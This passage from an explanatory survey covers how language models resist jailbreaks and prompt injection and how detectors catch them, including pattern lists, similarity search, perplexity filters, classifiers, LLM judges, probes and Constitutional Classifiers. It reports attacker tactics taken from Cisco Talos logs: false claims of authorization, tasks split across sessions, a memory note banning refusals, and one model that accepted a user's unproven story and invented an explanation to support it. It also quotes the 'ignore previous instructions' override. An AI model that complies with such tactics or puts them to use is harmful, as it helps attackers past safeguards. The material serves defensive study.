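Other researchers have varied the training method. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, had another model rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a fifth level to the instruction hierarchy for each user's saved settings, which rank above the user's messages.

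The training is limited by the examples it uses. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide tasks into goals and constraints, and found no conflicts between two goals in the training sets from OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. A banking assistant that is told to become a chef seems to face this kind of conflict. Adding examples of conflicting goals significantly improved two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a trained model can still give the user's request too much weight internally.

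### Results for models released in 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra come closest to showing whether known jailbreaks still work on a current model. The company used a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity harms, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker not used in Astra's training. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers it places around the model in production. It reports high refusal rates for Astra and lower ones for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, as expected of prompts designed to beat older models. In a separate test, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranked instructions.

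The prompts in OpenAI's set are not the ones that Reddit users shared in 2023, so a refusal rate on that set doesn't measure whether a model refuses an unedited DAN prompt. It seems safe to infer that a model that refuses newer, machine-written attacks would also refuse the DAN prompt.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives figures for known indirect prompt injections, which are placed in text that a tool returns. The "connectors" column covers attacks through connected services, and the other column covers stronger versions aimed at web search and function calls.

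| Model | Resisted, connectors | Resisted, search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 100% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | 99.9% | 89.7% |

Resistance to a fixed set of attacks can evidently rise very fast within one family of models. OpenAI dropped both tests from the Astra card because recent models had scored almost perfectly on them. All of these figures come from the models' developer.

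### Attacks over several messages

A multi-turn attack spreads the attempt over a conversation, so no single message has to look like a jailbreak prompt. In July 2026 researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. No model was fully resistant, and the highest success rate was 88% (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). Claude's guardrails also wrongly blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

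OpenAI's own multi-turn test uses attackers that read the model's replies and change their approach. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. If each attempt had an independent probability p of succeeding, the model would pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 37% when p is 1% and n is 100.

Progress on this test has been less steady. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT 5.5*, and OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol similar to GPT-5.5. Astra then improved on the earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training. Cisco ran its tests before Astra's release, so they don't cover it.

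### What attackers type

The best evidence of what criminals write comes from an analysis of attackers' prompt logs that Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published in August 2026. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor leave these logs on the computers that run them, and Talos collected logs that careless attackers had left accessible.

Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding. Many attackers said they owned the equipment they were attacking, or described the work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to report flaws. Others split a risky job into pieces across several sessions. The operators of one toolkit gave each AI agent a narrow task in neutral language, so no agent had the whole plan.

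A man running a bulk-mail operation asked the model whether it was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the messages "phishing-adjacent". He replied that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. The model accepted this without proof, reversed its view and invented an explanation for file names that contradicted his claim.

Parts of the old persona prompt still appear in the logs. A fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, saved a claim in the model's memory that every target was "pre-approved", along with an instruction to act without ethical refusals. The DAN prompt also claimed an exemption and banned refusals, but the saved note applies to every later session without anyone pasting it in again. A Spanish-speaking attacker gave an agent the identity of a criminal hacker. The model still refused to look for flaws in a Telegram app, and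 the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which complied.

Some models resisted at length. Several asked for proof of authorization before testing a company's systems, though repeating "bug bounty" was sometimes enough to make them continue. Another refused to keep helping a man who appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs for use in attacks that flood websites with traffic, but it had already built his basic tools.

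The logs can't show how often attacks succeed, because Talos only describes cases and more careful attackers would have left fewer traces. The attackers were also using coding tools, not talking to a bank's assistant as customers. Still, the cases suggest that a deployer should worry about plausible lies as well as famous prompts. Biasini of Talos advised companies, "Don't trust model guardrails," in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

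### Small, older, open-weight and fine-tuned models

The improvements described above protect a deployer only if its model has them. A business that had kept its application on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 would have gained nothing from the November update. The problem lasts longer with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the provider can't change copies already on other people's computers.

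Shen and colleagues found that prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on such models. The best prompt succeeded 95.0% of the time on Vicuna, an open model that had learned to refuse some requests by training on another model's answers. Dolly, an early open model released for commercial use, answered 85.7% of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak prompt. Anyone still running those model files should expect the same behavior today. Newer small models may do much better, but the gains Chen and colleagues got from extra training suggest that models of 9 to 12 billion parameters could still be improved in late 2026.

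Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can strengthen a model's resistance to jailbreaks, as the work on instruction hierarchies shows, or remove it. When Guo and colleagues needed a strong attacker for one of their tests, they started from a version of GPT-5 that had been fine-tuned to remove its safety guardrails. That removal was deliberate, so it doesn't show how much a bank would weaken a model by training it on something like old customer-service conversations. But such training changes the same weights that the provider adjusted during safety training, and the provider's published results describe the model before that change. A deployer that fine-tunes a model therefore needs to test its refusals again, and the old public prompts are an easy place to start.

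## How does a detector recognise a jailbreak from the prompt alone?

An input filter examines only the message. It can check the message against a list of known phrases, measure how similar it is to known jailbreak prompts, or measure how predictable its text is. It can also run the message through a small trained classifier or use a general language model to judge it. Checking for known phrases takes the least computation, and using a general language model usually takes the most.

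### Word and pattern lists

The simplest detector is a list of forbidden phrases, usually written as regular expressions, which are patterns that can each match many similar strings. An entry for the override prompt might match "ignore", "disregard" or "forget", then up to three other words, then "previous", "prior" or "above". The software checks the raw text against every pattern and normally flags the prompt if it finds at least one match. The check needs no model and takes almost no time.

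*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of jailbreak detectors, describes pattern-matching rules as fast and easy to interpret. A bank can see exactly which pattern blocked a customer's prompt. But a pattern only matches wording its author thought of. For example, a pattern for "do anything now" catches the DAN prompt and its copies but misses the same prompt under another name.

False alarms have the same cause. The pattern above also matches an email that begins "please ignore my previous email". Requiring the word "instructions" to follow would prevent this match, but the pattern would then miss a prompt that says "ignore everything above".

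### Similarity search

A similarity search compares meaning instead of wording. It uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (its embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the steps. The deployer collects known attacks from public repositories, research datasets and its own testing, embeds them, and stores the embeddings with labels. When a message arrives, the detector embeds it with the same model and looks for close matches among the stored embeddings.

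Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a detector of this kind. They started with 15,237 unsafe examples from a public dataset, removed duplicates and fragments, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two existing detectors confirmed it as unsafe. That left a library of 13,811 English prompts. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, scaled so that the whole list has length 1. If f(x) is the embedding of message x and C is the set of embeddings in the library, the score is

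s(x) = max f(x) · c, taken over every c in C

The dot again means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Because every embedding has length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The detector flags the message if s(x) reaches the threshold. The researchers tried many thresholds on held-out data, looking for the one that detected the most jailbreaks while keeping the false-positive rate at or below 1%. They chose 0.66 for use across four languages. Checking a message takes one pass through the embedding model and a database lookup.

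Because the score is a maximum, adding a prompt to the library can never lower it, so at a fixed threshold a bigger library flags more jailbreak prompts and more harmless messages. When Alanova and colleagues went from a quarter of their library to all of it, the detection rate on one English test set rose from 94.8% to 98.1%, and the false-positive rate rose from 63% to 80%. The threshold in that test was evidently far too loose for real use.

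Similarity search suits prompts that people copy and lightly edit. With false positives held to 1%, Alanova and colleagues detected about 92% of the English prompts in a set of template-like attacks, but only 3% in their most varied set. Translating the template-like attacks lowered the detection rate by 4 to 13 points, so *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* overstates the method's strength when it describes similarity search as working regardless of language.

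The typical false alarm is harmless role-play, because it is close in meaning to the persona prompts in the library.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter needs no library. It uses a language model to measure how predictable a message is. For a message W of n tokens, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula:

PPL(W) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

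Pr is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all n tokens. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter flags messages whose perplexity is above the threshold.

Researchers proposed this filter against a 2023 attack in which a program adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a forbidden request. The program keeps swapping tokens for ones that make a refusal less likely, so the suffix usually looks like gibberish and has very high perplexity.

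Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the filter on five open models. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in a public set of plain harmful requests, so all of those requests passed and only the added suffixes could trigger the filter. At most 1% of the attacks got through.

The paper also tests a version that measures perplexity in windows of 10 tokens and flags the message if any window is above the threshold. This helps because averaging over the whole message can hide a short suffix. Suppose a message has 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 8,000. The perplexity of the whole message is only about 55, but that of a window inside the suffix is about 8,000.

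A persona prompt has no such stretch. It is written in grammatical sentences, and its words are about as predictable to a language model as those of any other odd story. DAN may even be unusually predictable to a recent model, because the model's training text probably included many copies of it. Perplexity doesn't measure what a prompt asks for, which is what makes a persona prompt a jailbreak. When Wang and colleagues ran a whole-message filter on 1,000 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, it flagged none of them. It also missed 62% of the suffix attacks in their test, perhaps because they took their threshold from a different set of requests.

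False alarms are a serious problem too. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure perplexity and found that it was very high for suffix attacks. But after trying many kinds of ordinary prompts, they concluded that false positives were a significant difficulty. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics are naturally hard to predict. A bank's customers might well paste in account numbers or transaction codes, which are also hard to predict. Jain and colleagues found that their windowed filter flagged roughly one in ten harmless instructions. They called that rate untenable for blocking and suggested passing flagged messages to other defenses.

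Measuring perplexity takes one pass of a language model over the message. This can add almost no computation if the assistant's own model supplies the probabilities, since it computes them anyway. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to applications, uses a separate small model, GPT-2 Large. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* describes two tests in the toolkit. One checks for extreme perplexity at the start or end of a message, with an example threshold of 1,845.65. The other divides the message's length by its perplexity, with an example threshold of 89.79.

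The second test is meant to catch fluent jailbreak prompts by giving long, predictable text a high score. A 2,400-character message with a perplexity of 20 scores 120, while a 200-character message with the same perplexity scores 10. The test would probably flag many full-length DAN prompts, but it would also flag a long, well-written letter that a customer pastes in.

Newer suffix attacks produce fluent text. In Jain and colleagues' tests, attack programs that also tried to keep perplexity low mostly failed to jailbreak the model, but optimization methods have improved since. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty instead of a single spike. The detector compares the uncertainty at each token with the uncertainty over the system prompt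 and keeps a running total, which returns to zero after an isolated spike but grows if the uncertainty stays high. This method still targets machine-made suffixes, and a persona prompt written in one consistent style may show no such rise.

### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns the difference between jailbreak prompts and harmless messages from labeled examples. Developers usually start with an encoder, a language model that reads a whole text at once and produces a representation of it instead of generating more text. They add a final layer with one output per class and train the model on the examples.

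A classifier that uses embeddings has much in common with a similarity search. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared the two after training an embedding model to push harmful and harmless examples apart. The classifier was right 94.4%, 95.5% and 82.2% of the time on three datasets. Measuring the distance to the nearest prototype, a point representing a group of examples, gave 94.1%, 95.2% and 80.5%. The classifier added little because most of the useful information was already in the trained embeddings.

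**Prompt Guard 1.** Meta released Prompt Guard, a widely used classifier of this kind, in July 2024. It is a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's multilingual encoder mDeBERTa-v3-base. The "86M" in its name refers to the 86 million parameters in the main network. Another 192 million parameters store the input embeddings for its large vocabulary.

Meta trained Prompt Guard 86M on a mixture of harmless examples and attacks, according to the model's documentation. The harmless examples came from open datasets of web text and of ordinary prompts and instructions for language models. The attacks came from open collections of prompt injections and jailbreaks, to which Meta added its own synthetic injections and attacks from tests of earlier versions.

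The first version sorts text into three classes:

- "Jailbreak" covers explicit attempts to override the system prompt or the model's training. Meta's example is an override sentence followed by a request for the system prompt.
- "Injection" covers instructions that seem out of place, such as a line on a web page asking the model to recommend one product over all others.
- "Benign" covers everything else.

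The model computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

For example, raw scores of 0 for benign, 1 for injection and 6 for jailbreak would give a jailbreak probability of about 0.99. Meta recommends using only the jailbreak probability for users' messages, because users need to be free to give a model instructions. For text from web searches or other tools, which should rarely contain instructions, Meta adds the jailbreak and injection probabilities. In Meta's examples, a request for a poem gets a jailbreak probability of 0.00001 and an override message gets 0.99994.

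According to Meta, prompts complex enough to defeat a model's safety training, such as DAN prompts, tend to be easier for the classifier to detect. The parts that help a persona prompt work, such as the claimed exemption from rules and the ban on refusing, are also rare in ordinary messages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the classifier detected 97.5% of jailbreaks from a dataset not used in training, with a false positive rate of 3.9%.

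The "injection" class was less successful. In manual tests for *PromptShield* (2025), the classifier labeled the message "hello!" an injection. After contacting the model's developers, the researchers used the "jailbreak" score to measure prompt injection instead.

In *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta dropped version 1's injection class as "too broad to be useful" and kept two labels, benign and malicious. A message counts as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. The detector is therefore not meant to flag a plain request for something forbidden or, arguably, a persona prompt that never mentions rules or instructions.

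For version 2, Meta expanded the training data and changed the training objective. The usual objective penalizes the model for giving the correct label a low probability. The new one also penalizes very large raw scores on harmless examples, which discourages the model from becoming overconfident about the harmless texts it was trained on. Meta credits this penalty with most of the improvement on unfamiliar data. On Meta's private English test, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

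Version 1 ranked messages better than that figure suggests. A randomly chosen jailbreak prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless message 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.8% for version 2. But some harmless messages scored as high as real attacks. Keeping false positives to 1% meant raising the threshold above those messages, which also put it above most of the attacks.

Version 2 also splits text into tokens in a way that better resists tricks such as inserted spaces. It adds a smaller model with 22 million parameters, which checks 512 tokens in 19 milliseconds on a data-center chip, compared with 92 milliseconds for the larger model. The smaller model is weaker in languages other than English.

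Both versions process at most 512 tokens at a time, and many persona prompts are longer than that. Meta advises splitting long messages and scanning the pieces in parallel. Its sample code for version 1 instead cuts off everything past the limit, so a deployer who copied it unchanged would leave the end of a long message unscanned.

Such a classifier is cheap to run. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* page from Groq, a company that hosts models, lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens, or about $0.00002 for a 500-token message.

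Small classifiers tend to react too strongly to certain words. *JavelinGuard* (2025) lists harmless messages with "trigger" keywords among the cases that a lightweight detector needs to handle better. Small classifiers also miss attacks unlike their training examples. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the first Prompt Guard flagged all 1,000 human-written jailbreak prompts, but only 6% of the prompts from an attack that uses another model to write them.

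### A language model as judge

The most flexible method is to give a general language model a description of a jailbreak and ask whether the message fits it. The judge used for *PromptShield* receives a definition of prompt injection and the text to check, and must answer 1 or 0. The deployer can change what the judge flags by editing the definition, without retraining the model.

OpenAI Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to applications, includes a judge of this kind. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* defines its target as manipulation meant to get around safety or policy limits, rather than harmful content in general. This includes attempts to override instructions, disguised requests, role-play or fiction used to justify restricted content, and emotional pressure.

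By default, the check reads up to 10 turns of the conversation so it can detect a request that builds up gradually. In the example configuration, the judge is GPT-4.1 mini, which returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The check flags the conversation if the confidence reaches 0.7. A deployer can also ask for a written reason, but leaving it out cut the median delay by 40% on average in OpenAI's tests.

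The method is slow. The median delay was 1.5 seconds with GPT-4.1 mini and 7.4 seconds with GPT-5. The deployer also pays for a model call on every message, and the sample result in the documentation used 1,290 tokens.

The model writes its confidence score as part of its answer, so 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of a jailbreak. In OpenAI's benchmark, GPT-4.1 detected every attack at a 1% false positive rate, while GPT-4.1 mini, the default, detected none. The smaller model probably gave some harmless conversations its highest confidence scores, so any threshold that excluded them also missed every attack.

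A judge is itself a language model, and an attacker's message may contain instructions aimed at it. The judge can also flag a harmless question that sounds dangerous.

### GuardrailAgent

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, combine a library of known prompts with a model judge. Their system checks a message in two steps:

1. It compares the message with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts, including prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection, and computes a score from the three most similar. If the match is close enough, the system refuses the message.
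2. Otherwise, it checks the message against short summaries of the attack strategies in 30 research papers. The aim is to recognize a known technique in new wording.

The software builds and updates both collections automatically. It searches for popular jailbreak datasets and new papers, and a language model writes the summaries. A second agent checks the assistant's answers. When it catches a jailbreak the first agent missed, the system can add that prompt to the library.

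In the researchers' tests, the strategy summaries alone were enough to detect most kinds of attack. The stored prompts helped more against attacks in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt, because the rewritten prompts vary too much for a short summary to describe.

Chang and colleagues also tried to get past the library by having a model replace words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts to lower their similarity scores. The score fell below the threshold for 232 prompts, but only 48 of those also passed the second step, and only 20 then got a forbidden answer from the assistant. The rewriting targeted only the similarity score, so the test doesn't show how the system would do against someone trying to defeat both steps.

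In another test, the researchers appended instructions meant to make the judge report uncertainty. None reliably did so, but the detection rate fell from 93% to 86% in the worst case. The researchers attribute the drop to the added text obscuring the original prompt.

The false alarms show how much a library depends on its labels. The system matched one harmless test message, a request to act as a software engineer and suggest a debugging exercise for interns, to a stored prompt that sets up a "Coding Mentor". It matched another, a request for a one-day tour of Rome, to a stored request for a travel itinerary. The published excerpts of both stored prompts look like ordinary requests. Both prompts came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which identified jailbreaks mostly by users' own tags, so some entries may never have been jailbreak prompts.

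The input check takes 6.8 seconds on average and uses about 10,100 tokens, roughly eight times as many as in OpenAI's sample result. It costs about $0.006 per message, roughly 300 times the price of running a 500-token message through Prompt Guard 2 on Groq.

### Four messages, five methods

Suppose a bank forbids its assistant to recommend investments, and the assistant receives these four messages:

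- **Override:** the standard "ignore previous instructions" sentence, followed by a demand for a share tip.
- **DAN-style persona:** a long message that names a character, claims it has no rules, forbids refusals, demands two answers and asks for the same tip.
- **Reworded persona:** a short story about an outspoken retired adviser, with a request for the share he would tell a friend to buy. It mentions neither DAN nor any rules.
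- **Harmless email:** an employee's request to polish a note to colleagues that begins "please ignore my previous email".

The scores in the table are illustrative, as are the perplexity and classifier thresholds. The pattern list contains the "ignore … previous" pattern from above and a few phrases from DAN prompts. The perplexity figure is the highest in any 10-token window.

| Method and threshold | Override | DAN-style persona | Reworded persona | Harmless email |
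|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list, 1 match | 1 (flag) | 3 (flag) | 0 | 1 (flag) |
| Similarity search, 0.66 | 0.93 (flag) | 0.90 (flag) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Perplexity filter, 1,000 | 150 | 210 | 120 | 140 |
| Small classifier, 0.5 | 0.99 (flag) | 0.99 (flag) | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Model judge, 0.7 | 0.95 (flag) | 0.97 (flag) | 0.74 (flag) | 0.04 |

Every method except the perplexity filter easily detects the two famous prompts. The filter misses them because none of the four messages has unusually high perplexity. It would flag a message if someone added a random-looking suffix to it.

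The reworded persona is much harder to detect because it shares no phrases with the pattern list and reads more like ordinary fiction than like DAN. Lowering the threshold of the similarity search or the classifier enough to catch it would also flag the harmless email, which scores higher on both. The email scores higher because it shares words with the override prompt that the persona avoids.

The judge can tell the two messages apart by their purpose. But its score for the story is only just above the threshold and could easily be lower. Asking for a share tip isn't harmful in general, so the judge is unlikely to flag it unless the bank puts its rule in the judge's instructions.

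To save money, the bank could use the judge only to review messages that a cheaper detector has flagged. The judge would then clear the employee's email, which the pattern list flagged by mistake, but the reworded persona would never reach the judge. GuardrailAgent does the reverse and examines more closely the messages that its library did not flag. This gives it a chance to catch the reworded persona, but every harmless message that the library does not flag must also go through the slow check, and a false match in the library blocks a customer without further review.

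## What can a detector learn from the model's internal state and its answer?

A detector can often identify a jailbreak prompt from the model's activations, and this takes very little extra computation because the model produces them anyway. The detector can also check the answer, where the forbidden material has to appear if the jailbreak works, however new the prompt's wording is. Anthropic has combined both kinds of evidence in one detection layer and published unusually detailed results.

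Only whoever runs the model can read its activations. A bank that uses a model through a provider's online service therefore depends on the provider for an internal detector, but can add its own output filter.

### Linear probes

The simplest probe is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the activations. Developers run the model on labeled examples, record the activations x for each token at one layer, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b:

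z = w · x + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The second line is the logistic function, which turns any score z into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts w and b to make p high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones, and the probe raises a flag when p is above the threshold. The probe can work even when a persona prompt has stopped the model from refusing, because the model usually still represents the request as harmful.

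A probe needs little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model over the same text takes about 8 billion operations per token.

A message has many tokens, so the probe needs a rule for combining their scores. Averaging can hide a harmful passage in a long input. Suppose that 10 tokens in a 10,000-token document score 8 and the rest score −2. The average is −1.99, which looks harmless, while the highest score is still 8. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this problem in probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their new designs use the highest token score, or the highest weighted average over ten neighboring tokens.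 The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini. However, the probes did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current token. The researchers trained it on more than a million labeled pieces of conversations in which an AI agent does computer tasks. Because they labeled each piece separately, the probe could learn to give a high score to a harmful request and a low one to the refusal that follows it. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1%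 of the harmful pieces in the test data, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text.

The team also replayed attacks that people had written against the underlying model. With the probe, the estimated attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. This estimate counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the answer, so some harmful text could have come before the flag. Because the attacks were replayed, attackers also had no chance to adapt to the probe.

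### Comparing gradients

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is an internal detector that needs only four example prompts. It pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, a list of how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. For some parameters, the gradients of unsafe prompts point in similar directions, while those of harmless prompts do not.

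The method has three steps:

1. The researchers compute gradients for two unsafe and two harmless prompts. They divide the results into rows and columns, about 2.5 million slices for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.
2. For each slice, they measure the cosine between each prompt's gradient and the average unsafe gradient. They keep the slice if the unsafe prompts' average cosine is more than 1 higher than the harmless prompts'. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the harmless gradients in these slices must on average point the opposite way.
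3. For a new message, the detector computes the gradient with "Sure" and compares it with the stored unsafe gradient in every slice it kept. It averages the cosines and flags the message if the result is above 0.25.

GradSafe detected 66.7% of the unsafe prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, detected 39.6%. About three quarters of each detector's flags were correct. On XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, GradSafe detected 95.0% of the unsafe prompts, and its published precision implies that it also flagged about 32 of the 250 harmless ones. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and many of the test prompts are plain harmful requests, so these results are only indirect evidence about persona prompts.

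### Confidence in the first token

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use a number that the model produces as it begins to answer, the probability of its most likely first token. They found that models are often less certain how to begin when the message is a jailbreak prompt, and they attribute this to the same conflicts and training gaps that Wei and colleagues described. If zₖ is the model's raw score for token k, the confidence is

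P = max exp(zₖ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ), taken over every token k

and the detector flags the message if P is below the threshold. The number τ, the temperature, spreads the probabilities out when it is above 1. This can change which of two messages looks more certain. Suppose one message gives three possible tokens raw scores of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. With τ = 1 the second message has the higher confidence (0.79 against 0.73), but with τ = 2 the first does (0.62 against 0.58).

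The researchers also put a short instruction before the user's message, such as a statement that the model is a good assistant. This raises the model's confidence more on harmless messages than on jailbreak prompts.

They report results as AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen jailbreak prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless message. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table covers hand-written competing-objectives attacks, the type that most of a DAN prompt belongs to.

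| Model | Perplexity | GradSafe | First token only | First token with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

Perplexity is useless here, as expected for fluent prompts. Without the added instruction, first-token confidence works well only on Llama 2. On Vicuna 7B it is slightly worse than chance, so that model tends to be more certain when it answers a jailbreak prompt than an ordinary one. The detector relies on jailbreak prompts making the model less certain of its first token, and this happens less with Vicuna because it refuses less readily than Llama 2.

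The method adds almost no running time. A batch of harmless prompts took 394 seconds without a detector, 396 with this one and 405 with GradSafe. But when attackers had full access to the model and optimized their prompts against the detector, its AUROC on Vicuna 7B fell to 0.48. Attacks optimized on other models transferred poorly, and the detector still scored about 0.9 against them.

### The "toxic persona" feature

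OpenAI researchers found an internal signal for persona prompts while studying why a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, starts to behave maliciously in general (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, of which only 64 could be active at any token.

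One feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and on jailbreak prompts and offensive passages in chat data. When they artificially increased its activity, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil villain.

To test whether the feature could detect persona prompts, they took 15,000 prompts from Shen and colleagues' collection and 15,000 ordinary instructions from a public dataset. They used another OpenAI model to identify the persona jailbreaks, and scored each prompt by the feature's highest activation. This score separated persona jailbreaks from the ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from the other prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection with an AUROC of 0.93.

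The comparison with ordinary instructions was fairly easy because most of them involve no character. A deployer would want to know how the feature reacts when a customer asks for a villain's lines in a play. The figure of 0.93 is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe all 15,000 prompts as jailbreaks, but Shen and colleagues labeled only 1,405 of their 15,140 prompts that way, so the comparison group probably contains many regular prompts. An AUROC also averages over all thresholds, so it can be high even when a detector misses most attacks at a strict false-positive limit.

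### Reading the answer

In the earlier bank example, a short story about a retired adviser got past four of the five input detectors. If the assistant responds to the story, its answer will name a share to buy. An output filter that detects investment recommendations can catch this answer without access to the prompt.

To get through a pipeline with a filter on each side, an attacker's message has to meet three conditions at once. Let a(x) be the input filter's score for message x, b(y) the output filter's score for answer y, and A and B the two thresholds. The attack succeeds only if

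a(x) < A, and y contains the forbidden material, and b(y) < B

If the output filter checks the answer while the model is writing it, b must stay below B at every check. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities that the message passes the input filter, that the model then complies, and that the resulting answer passes the output filter.

An attacker can disguise the request and tell the model to disguise its answer, but the model may then give worse answers. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly in plain text. Under two attacks that used such disguises, its score fell to 49% and 32.3%.

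An output filter reads only the model's answer, so it can fail when the answer's meaning depends on the question. Suppose a customer asks whether to put her savings into a particular company's shares, and the assistant replies, "Yes, that would suit you well." The filter can't tell from the reply alone that it recommends an investment. An exchange classifier can, because it reads the question and the reply together.

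### Anthropic's 2025 system

Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. In the example from Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

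The developers need very few human-written attacks, because language models generate most of the training data from this list. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every permitted and forbidden category, and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals.
2. Software makes varied copies of these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and placing them inside known jailbreak prompts. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
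3. The developers fine-tune language models on the results, together with a large set of harmless messages. One becomes the input filter and another the output filter.

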